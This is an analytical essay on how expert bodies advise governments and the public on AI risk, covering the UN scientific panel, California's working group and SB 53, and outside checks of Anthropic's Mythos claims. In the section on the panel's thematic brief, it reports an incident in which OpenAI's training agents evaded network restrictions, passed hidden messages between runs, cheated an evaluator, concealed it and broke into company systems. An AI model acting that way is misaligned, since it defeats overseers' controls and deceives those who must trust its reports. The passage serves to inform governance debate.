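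But a statement that every member accepts doesn't show how much further some of them would go. The panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A member who thinks there is a 1% chance of this and one who thinks there is a 30% chance could both accept that wording. A government would want to know which figure most members are closer to, and the panel could tell it by surveying them anonymously and publishing the spread of their answers.

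Ressa also described the report as the minimum that all the members agreed on, which slightly overstates their agreement. According to the report's disclaimer, the members broadly agree with the findings, but no member has to endorse every point. Readers can't tell which findings had dissenters.

The co-chairs were more outspoken in their own statements. Ressa said in the press release that the risks "to our species" were too high on the current path, but the panel did not adopt that statement as a finding.

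### Advice without recommendations

At the launch, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before their release. He called the question urgent because the American government had just withdrawn two of Anthropic's models and reinstated them the night before. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's job, and that doing so would make its work political and give governments less reason to trust its evidence. Ressa added that the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it made no recommendations.

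Their argument is strongest where governments disagree about what they want. Scientists can estimate how often a model helps people write malware, but they have no special authority to decide how much economic growth a country should give up to prevent that.

The policy is less helpful to countries with few experts. The panel reports that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI and adapt their rules. Such a government gets a long list of problems and little guidance on which to tackle first. A large country loses much less because it can ask its own specialists what to do.

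The panel also doesn't keep strictly to its rule. Its preliminary report states that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. It also says the "most urgent governance shift required" is from policing individual pieces of content to regulating the design of persuasive systems. Most readers would call these recommendations. The panel could handle such cases more openly by making its advice conditional, for example by writing that if a government wants to reduce a certain harm, the evidence favours one measure over another. This would leave the choice of goals to politicians.

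### The comparison with the climate panel

People often compare the UN's AI panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reviewed climate science for governments since 1988. At the launch, a reporter from the news agency AFP suggested that the IPCC's early approach of describing the science had failed and that the AI panel might repeat the mistake. Bengio replied that scientists, including him and Ressa, could still take part in policy debates outside the panel.

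The IPCC also avoids telling governments what to do. The more important difference is the part that governments play in its work:

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments do | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members | Help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries |
| Who decides what the main text contains | The independent experts | The panel's members | The scientists who write it |
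| Time between full reports | About a year | A year | Six to seven years |

Government representatives approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. The process is slow and lets a reluctant government weaken the wording. Bengio cited the wrangling over these summaries as one reason to keep science and politics apart in the AI panel. But a government that has approved a sentence about the climate will find it awkward to dispute it later. Governments don't have to approve what the AI panel writes, so they can ignore it more easily.

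For AI, the extra speed is probably worth that loss. If time horizons kept doubling every seven months, they would grow about 4,000-fold in seven years, so a report that took as long as the IPCC's would be too out of date to be useful when it was published.

Speed makes mistakes more likely, and the UN panel has fewer established safeguards against them. At the IPCC, an assembly of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest and on preparing and reviewing reports. Oweke writes that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the AI panel, so they passed a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel would set its working methods. The panel's thematic briefs, short reports it can issue between annual ones, also get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

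### What governments did with the reports

Ministers discussed the International AI Safety Report at India's AI summit in February 2026. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarises a session there with Bengio, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and AISI's director, Adam Beaumont. Asked what had changed since the previous edition, Bengio pointed to the rise of AI agents that work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another, all with less human oversight. So far, the report has most clearly influenced other advisers, including the UN panel.

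The panel's findings reached governments through the General Assembly and the Global Dialogue. Bengio recalled that at a briefing in New York on June 19, member states asked many questions about the concentration of power and their dependence on foreign AI. When the report came out, Guterres sent it to every government and gave advice that the panel could not give. He told them "Do not wait", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

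The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, with the panel's findings on the agenda and more than 30 of its members due to attend. Ressa had told reporters that the prescribing would happen there. But the Dialogue is a place for governments to share what they are doing and look for common ground, and it has no power to make or enforce rules. At the end of November, Burnham was still calling for an international agreement that would keep humans in control of AI. The next session is planned for New York in 2027.

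The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, take no part in the main international discussions on AI governance. All of them can attend the Dialogue in Geneva, and they received the panel's report at the same time as the United States and China.

### The brief on the OpenAI incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on September 21, 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. It dealt with an incident at OpenAI between May and July, when AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and passed messages between runs that should have been separate. The agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging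 Face, a company that hosts open models and data. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps.

The brief came out only about two months after the events ended, much sooner than an annual report would have. The panel drew on an investigation by METR and wider research as well as both companies' disclosures, but it still depended on what the companies disclosed and what METR could see. It issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" and offered methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options rather than recommendations.

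In the United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio argued that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together outside a laboratory. The agents had a goal that conflicted with what people wanted, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them. The panel accepted that the immediate lesson was about neglected basic security. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

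In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel drew the wrong lesson. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes legitimate ways to reach it and enforces its rules weakly. They argue that presenting this as a problem with the model shifts blame away from the people who built and ran it. They would rely more on legal liability, whereas the panel stressed how hard liability would be to apply, for example in deciding what counts as reasonable care.

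Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. The panel explained that words such as "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour and didn't imply a humanlike mind. But elsewhere it wrote that agents had "willingly" risked getting no reward to benefit the group, a choice the agents had called a sacrifice. The critics reply that an agent's written reasoning is only plausible text based on its training data and the situation, not evidence of a motive.

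They are right that the panel should have kept to its own disclaimer. However, the agents got into Hugging Face's systems whatever their written reasoning meant. The two explanations are also compatible. OpenAI's weak security let the agents do damage, and its training produced agents that looked for a way out. OpenAI chose both the security and the training, so it could be liable under either explanation.

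The disagreement matters more for prevention. If poor security was the whole problem, companies can fix it with known methods, and the threat of lawsuits would give them a reason to. If training keeps producing agents that search for loopholes, better security will help only until the agents are good enough to defeat it. One incident isn't enough to tell which is true, though the panel notes that researchers have also observed misaligned goals elsewhere.

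### The brief on building capacity

In November the panel published a brief on what countries need in order to benefit from AI. The panel found that a country can benefit without building frontier models, according to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's innovation network (UNIN). Systems designed for specific tasks in health and farming have already brought documented benefits.

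The panel also found that models perform much worse in many languages with little written material online, and that users can get past safety protections more easily in some of them. The preliminary report had given an example from Tigrinya, a language spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

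Countries can check for such failures by writing tests with native speakers. This takes little computing power and no access to a company's secrets, since the testers can use the same model as everyone else. A health ministry in East Africa, for example, could find failures that a developer in California didn't think to test for.

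## California's expert working group and the law that followed

The UN panel advises every government, so it is hard to trace any particular law to its advice. The link is clearer in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill and asked a group of scholars how the state should regulate frontier models instead. They published their report in June 2025. Exactly one year after the veto, Newsom signed a law that cites it.

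### The veto of SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the vetoed bill, SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down, assess whether it could cause critical harm, and hire an outside auditor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state board would have overseen the rules. A developer whose model caused harm could have faced a penalty for a first offence of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for repeat offences.

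In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in the state. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

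According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Newsom said he would work on the issue with Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers and industry leaders. Google thanked him for the veto. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener called the veto a missed opportunity but said he looked forward to engaging with the group.

### How the group worked

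Li led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. About 20 other scholars from their institutions helped. The group released a draft for comment on March 18, 2025, and received more than 60 responses, at least a quarter each from universities, businesses and non-profits. It published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on June 17.

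The working group summarised the comments on its draft without naming who had sent them, so readers can't tell what any company asked for. It did list its changes. The final version contains more evidence of risk, more on whistleblowers who are not employees, and a stronger warning against using computing power alone to decide which models to regulate.

The group ran no tests of its own and relied mainly on the first International AI Safety Report for its account of what AI can do. It found that experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow or extremely rapid. Newsom had promised an analysis of where frontier models were heading, but the group mostly gave him principles for making policy without that knowledge.

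Much of the working group's evidence that the danger had grown since the veto came from the companies. OpenAI, for example, had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

### The lessons of tobacco, oil and the early internet

Bommasani and colleagues used the history of tobacco to show what can happen when companies alone hold evidence of harm. By the 1950s, outside studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. The first health warning required by the federal government, in 1966, was a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous". The companies had lobbied for this wording instead of stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in South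 Dakota. Lawsuits later exposed the deception, and in 1998 the four largest companies agreed to a settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

The group's second case was the oil industry, whose researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately while companies told the public the science was uncertain. The third was the internet. In 1988 a student's experimental program spread out of control and infected 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had warned of such weaknesses years earlier, but by then the weaknesses were built into the network and hard to remove.

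Some commenters objected that AI companies, unlike tobacco companies, already publish safety reports and let outsiders test their models. Bommasani and colleagues said they were not suggesting that AI companies had the same motives as tobacco companies.

In one respect, though, AI companies have more control over the evidence than tobacco companies had. Doctors found the link between smoking and cancer by studying smokers, which did not require a cigarette maker's permission. But when only a company's staff use a model, nobody outside the company can study it.

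### What the group recommended

Bommasani and colleagues called their approach "trust but verify". They wanted developers to tell the public how they obtain data, manage risks, protect model weights and test models before release, and how people use the models afterwards. The group argued that companies were still disclosing so little that they could say much more with almost no downside, even though disclosure often seems to conflict with trade secrets or security. It said companies could start with what their competitors already know.

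Disclosure alone would not be enough, because developers don't fully understand their own models. Outside testers are more numerous and varied than a company's staff, and have less reason to play down a problem. The group supported a safe harbour for them. It also wanted a way to pass their findings to everyone affected, since a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

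Existing laws mostly protect whistleblowers who report a crime or other violation. An employee who sees a company release a model against its own safety policy may have seen nothing illegal. The group therefore suggested that legislators consider protecting people, including contractors, who report dangers in good faith.

It also proposed a system for reporting incidents, similar to the one in aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports for the federal regulator. Developers would have to report certain harms, and users could choose to. The list of harms would start short, to avoid overwhelming officials with trivial reports, and grow as they learned more.

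### What SB 53 kept and what it lost

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became the first state law specifically on the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law deals with "catastrophic" risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. GovBuddy's *SB 53* has the full text.

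| What the group advised | What SB 53 does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety and security practices | Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and protecting weights, and must follow it | Adopted |
| Disclose how thorough and independent outside tests were | Large developers must summarise how far outsiders were involved | Weakened |
| Support third-party assessment and protect the researchers who do it | No required audits and no safe harbour | Dropped |
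| Disclose data sources and how people use models | Nothing, though a separate California law covers training data | Left out |
| Consider protecting staff who report dangers that break no law | Protects them if their job involves the risk of serious safety incidents | Mostly adopted |
| Consider protecting contractors | Covers employees only | Dropped |
| Make developers report incidents and let users do so | Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and the public may report too | Adopted, but for few kinds of incident |
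| Don't rely on computing power alone, or on ordinary measures of company size | Uses computing power, and applies the stricter duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million | Mostly rejected |
| Make the thresholds easy to update | A state department recommends changes each year, and the Legislature decides | Weakened |

Several of these losses came late in the legislative process. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed yearly outside audits from 2030, expressly to carry out the group's advice. Developers would also have had to disclose how much access they gave outside testers and how they restricted what testers could say. By September legislators had removed both requirements, along with the duty to publish risk assessments of models used in house. Developers now give the state confidential summaries of those assessments instead.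 The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

In its September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

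Bommasani and colleagues named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments for transparency. Legislators copied that sentence almost word for word into the law's opening findings, but left out "third-party evaluations".

The definition of an incident also became much narrower. In July, any theft of a frontier model's weights counted, but under the final law a theft counts only if someone is hurt or it leads to a catastrophe. If a criminal gang stole a developer's weights, SB 53 would therefore not require the developer to report the theft until the harm had happened.

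### What the public has learned so far

The law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks and a report on each new frontier model, though a system card can serve as the report. Anthropic published its framework in December 2025, and it covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control of AI. The leading companies already had similar documents, so the main change is that a company can now be fined for breaking its own rules or misleading the public about them.

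An early dispute under the law came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its own framework required for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work by themselves for long periods. The Midas Project made its case from published documents alone, but only the state's attorney general can sue, and a company can avoid such disputes by writing a vaguer framework.

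Incident reports are confidential, so the public would not learn from the state's reporting system whether OpenAI had reported the 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in hurt nobody, but it might still have counted as a reportable incident, because the law covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. California's first yearly summary of incidents is due in 2027 and will be anonymous.

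### Challenges from Washington and in court

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, which takes Congress or a court.

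Congress could replace SB 53 with a similar federal law. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a proposal by one Democrat and one Republican that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. The proposal would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

Bommasani and colleagues had warned that companies might challenge disclosure rules as compelled speech, which the US Constitution restricts. xAI has since challenged California's law on training data on those grounds. A district court refused to suspend that law, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has asked the appeals court to uphold the decision. A ruling for xAI could encourage a similar case against SB 53.

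Other states have followed California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026, lists New York and Illinois among the states with frontier AI laws and describes mandatory transparency as the right place to start.

### Whether the advice made a difference

Newsom's choice of Li drew attention to her business interests. Fortune (2024) reported that her AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million and that she had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047. The California Report's title page lists only her Stanford affiliation. Some of her co-authors had a different kind of stake. They compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the group used as a main source, and academics who study company disclosures naturally want more of them.

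Her ties were a good reason for fuller disclosure, but the group's advice doesn't seem to favour the industry. It recommended outside assessment and protection for independent testers. The law the Legislature passed contains neither, so it gave companies more of what they wanted than the group's recommendations did.

This also weakens the complaint that unelected experts had too much power. The group took no position on any bill, and legislators ignored its advice when they wanted to. The Senate passed the final version 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

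A more serious objection is that the group gave Newsom cover for a decision he had made for political reasons. Many of the group's ideas were not new, since SB 1047 already included published safety plans, whistleblower protection and outside audits. SB 53 also keeps the feature of SB 1047 that Newsom had criticised most, covering only the largest models, and uses the same computing threshold. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) praises the law as "commonsense guardrails". SB 53 dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, the shutdown requirement, the new state board and the large penalties for harm, none of which the group had argued against.

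Still, legislators took several amendments and much of the law's wording from the group's advice. The advice probably also made agreement easier, because Wiener could present his new bill as the plan of the governor's own experts. The evidence suggests that the scholars influenced what the law made companies disclose, but that politics determined how strict it would be.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

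Newsom asked the group for a report, not for continuing advice. When legislators rewrote SB 53 in early September 2025, about a week before the final vote, they had no permanent body of technical experts whose job was to tell them what they would lose by dropping the audits.

The US Congress once had such a body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 to advise it on subjects from nuclear waste to genetic testing. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on its board. Congressional committees requested most of the studies. For each study, OTA's staff gathered a panel of outside experts and interested parties, including companies and their critics, and sent drafts to many reviewers. The staff kept control of the text and usually set out several policies with the likely effects of each, leaving the choice to Congress.

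OTA produced about 750 reports this way, but a full study often took a year or two. Critics complained that Congress sometimes voted before a study was finished, and that other agencies could do the work. Some Republicans also thought OTA was biased, partly because it had doubted that President Reagan's planned missile shield could work. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 on a promise to shrink government, and they wanted to start with Congress's own budget. They stopped funding OTA in 1995, saving about $22 million a year. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

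A revived OTA would depend less on one politician than Newsom's group did, because both parties would oversee it and its staff could follow a bill through every amendment. It would have to work much faster than the old one, since even the California group's nine months is a long time in AI. It would also need a legal right to see company records, which the UN panel lacks.

Congress now gets technical advice from several places. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, mostly from existing research. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, has carried out technology assessments since 2002 and set up a larger science team in 2019. Committees also hear from outside witnesses, many of them from companies the committees are thinking of regulating. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, set up in 1989, writes short briefings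 for members of all parties. In California, a non-profit places scientists in legislators' offices for a year at a time.

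## What the public learns about AI risk

Legislators can ask an expert for a briefing, but most people learn about AI risk from the news, which often starts with a company's announcement. Independent institutions may check the announcement weeks or months later. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a good example of what such checks add, because outsiders examined the company's claims several times in seven months and published what they found.

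### What Anthropic claimed in April

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed a "leap" in finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wrote that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

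Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic described three flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed, one of which had gone unnoticed for 27 years. For many others, it published only digital fingerprints, which show that Anthropic had written something down by April, but not that the flaws were real or serious.

Commentators disagreed about how much to believe Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a regular critic of AI companies, thought the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors, and wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that to some degree "we were played". The computer scientist Cal Newport wanted people to discount companies' claims almost entirely until outsiders had verified them. He also suggested, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just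 Hype?*, that Mythos might be little more than an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, tuned for a handful of benchmarks. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made a video about the model within days of its announcement, faced complaints that he had been too alarmist. He answered in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on whether people had exaggerated its abilities.

### The British tests and how the news reported them

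AISI published its first results on April 13 in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It reported that the model succeeded at 73% of attempts on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, a difference that is hard to reconcile with Newport's suggestion.

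These results supported half of Anthropic's claim. They showed that the model was unusually good at attacking practice targets, but AISI had not counted flaws in real software, so Anthropic's figure of "thousands" remained unchecked. The practice networks also had no defenders, as in the later test of Kimi K3, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

Two news reports on this test left very different impressions. The Decoder's headline was *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Tom Quinn's report for the technology site DIGIT began by saying it was still unclear whether Mythos was a fundamental threat. Both reports included the test's main limitation, but someone who saw only The Decoder's headline would not know that the networks were simulations or that the model started with access to them.

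Quinn's article had the opposite problem. Its summary contrasted the model's strength on isolated tasks with its struggles on complex attacks. That fairly described the model's success rates, since it finished the long attack in only 30% of attempts. But AISI had found the more significant improvement over the last model on those complex attacks, so the summary would have misled a reader who wanted to know what had changed.

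AISI soon updated its findings. In April the model had failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial control system, though AISI cautioned that this did not prove the model was bad at such attacks. Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of the model. On May 13, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version had finished the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts and the company network simulation in six of ten.

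The Decoder correctly reported in its new headline that Mythos was the first model to clear all of the British agency's attack simulations, but there were only two. Ten attempts at each simulation is also a small sample. If the two versions were equally good at the company network simulation, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as three successes against six more than a third of the time.

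### Epoch AI's review in June

By June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) had combined results from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The intervals overlap, so the gap between the two models is less certain than their lead over the trend.

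Epoch AI also found why well-informed people had contradicted each other. Some sceptics had correct figures showing that GPT-5.5 was about as good as an early version of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's partners had received a much stronger version. Others had relied on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations and found that they were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This increase is weaker support for Anthropic than it appears, because the company had also promised up to $100 million of free use of the model. An organisation that suddenly searches far more of its code will find more flaws even if its tools are no better.

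Older tools had also been doing well. The maintainers of curl, a heavily examined program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. Its advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better identified which flaws were serious.

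This review rejected the charge of pure hype, but it also corrected Anthropic by separating two skills that the company had announced together. Several of the scores came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own publications, so the review still depended partly on the companies.

### Counting the fixes

In April, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days, and in May it put up a public dashboard of its findings. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, shared the first figures with a mailing list for security specialists. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, and maintainers had fixed 97 of them. The Next Web focused on this gap and also reported that people had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws, compared with 6,202 candidates. For open-source software at least, the "thousands" of flaws cited in April were still mostly the model's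 own estimate.

In November the security company VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment. Its researcher Patrick Garrity had been tracking the project since April. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

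The figures are correct, but the comparison between them is misleading. According to the dashboard itself, where Anthropic (2026) explains its terms, the 37,966 are candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, and Anthropic had told maintainers about 5,087 flaws in all. Nobody can fix a flaw that they haven't heard about. The dashboard also counted 629 flaws for which maintainers had released a fix, whether or not they had replied to Anthropic, whereas VulnCheck used the 217 that the project's public ledger marked as fixed. The choice of numbers makes an enormous difference:

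| Fixes counted | Compared with | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked as fixed in the ledger | 37,966 candidates | 0.6% |
| 217 marked as fixed in the ledger | 5,276 ledger entries, without duplicates and withdrawn findings | 4% |
| 629 with a released fix | 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers | 12% |

The last row is the fairest measure of what happened after maintainers got a report. The share of reported flaws with a known fix had doubled from 6% in May, but nearly nine in ten still had none. This measure excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft found and repaired in their own products, which outsiders can't count.

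VulnCheck's claims about reliability were better supported. Anthropic gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2%, but this covers only the findings that security firms had reviewed, about a sixth of the total. It also counts real flaws that someone else had already reported. The firms prioritize the findings that seem most serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic admitted in October that human checking was its bottleneck. It had begun sending many findings to maintainers without that check. By November, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as minor and not yet judged the other nine.

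This also weakens Epoch AI's June conclusion that Mythos was especially good at avoiding false alarms and ranking flaws. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers put only 51.3% in those categories. But curl is an unusually hard test, and Anthropic's figures mix findings from Mythos with those from other Claude models.

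VulnCheck's argument about danger is weaker. It traced the discovery of 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. But Anthropic found these flaws to have them fixed, so the small number is weak evidence of what criminals could do if they had a model like Mythos.

Some reporters repeated VulnCheck's interpretation within days. DIGIT put it in the headline of *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes? Not So Much* (2026). Poireault (2026) gave a fuller account in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, and asked Anthropic for comment but got no reply before publication. He also introduced an error by describing the 4,866 reported flaws as almost 13% of the 5,276 relevant ones. They are 92% of the relevant flaws and 13% of all the candidates.

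Cornelißen, who runs a small German website, compared VulnCheck's figures with the dashboard line by line. He also pointed out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and disclosed that he runs a competing scanner.

A week after VulnCheck's count, Anthropic announced that it would give maintainers less time before making flaws public. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the limit for serious flaws falls from 90 days to 30 in January 2027, and the company will start publishing overdue reports. Anthropic said it made the change because different AI models increasingly find the same flaws, so the flaws don't stay secret for long. Garrity had made a similar point in September, but the timing alone doesn't show that he influenced the decision. Publishing the overdue reports will let outsiders examine many more of the findings behind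 the totals.

Someone who followed the whole story would have had a much more accurate view than the April announcement gave them, but few people follow a story like this for seven months. Someone who read one headline in April and another in November might reasonably conclude that Mythos was first a catastrophe and then a failure.

### What polls measure

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 2026, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% said AI was developing too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

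The margin of error in a random sample of 1,000 people is about three percentage points, too small to explain results this lopsided. The wording of the questions matters more. People may think AI is developing too fast because they worry about their jobs, their children's homework or human extinction, and AP-NORC's figure combines people with any of these concerns. Quinnipiac's figure combines people who are "somewhat" and "very" concerned. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at one in a hundred could reasonably be somewhat concerned, so 73% is not the share of people who expect a disaster.

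Our World in Data, which publishes research and data on global problems, compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). Negative views were more common than positive ones in all five. The surveys used different wording, so one badly phrased question is unlikely to explain the result.

Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Part of this gap may reflect who answers, since people in poorer countries who take online surveys tend to be more urban and educated than the rest of the population. But the gap is also a reason to doubt that people worry simply because they know the evidence, since the major international reports are available everywhere.

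None of these polls shows what caused people's opinions. Americans polled in September or October answered after the Mythos announcement, the break-in by OpenAI's agents and months of news about jobs. To find the effect of one of these, a pollster would have to ask the same question shortly before and after it, and even then other news could affect the answers.

### Worry and knowledge

Measuring what people know about AI requires questions with correct answers, because how worried people are doesn't reliably show how well informed they are. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked roughly 11,000 US adults six such questions, which tested whether they could recognise everyday uses of AI, such as filtering spam. Only 30% got all six right, according to *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (2023).

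That quiz is now old, and it didn't test knowledge of risk. Someone could know how a spam filter works without knowing whether outsiders had tested a new model. A better quiz might ask whether AISI had shown that Mythos could break into well-defended networks. The correct answer is that AISI's tests couldn't determine whether Mythos could do so. Both a frightened reader and a dismissive one could easily get this wrong.

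### Whom people trust

An independent report can only change minds if people believe it. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in various groups to develop AI in the public interest. University researchers and the US military ranked highest, and about half of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in each. Facebook ranked last. The survey was conducted in 2018, before most people had used a chatbot, and it measured trust in these groups to build AI, which is different from trust in what they say about it.

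More recent figures suggest that distrust extends to government. Pew surveyed more than 5,000 US adults in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About six in ten had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, and about as many lacked confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. This could be a problem for an institute like AISI, whose findings come from inside a government.

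Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that trust is the problem. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes him as arguing in August that people's negative view of AI is "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and that warnings from AI leaders are not its main cause. Amodei traced the distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry back decades. He has given many warnings about AI himself, so he has a reason to prefer this explanation. The polls are consistent with it, but also with the view that years of warnings have frightened people.

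### Experiments on warnings and expert statements

A randomised experiment can distinguish between these explanations. Researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups, so the message is the only systematic difference between the groups. They then compare the groups' answers.

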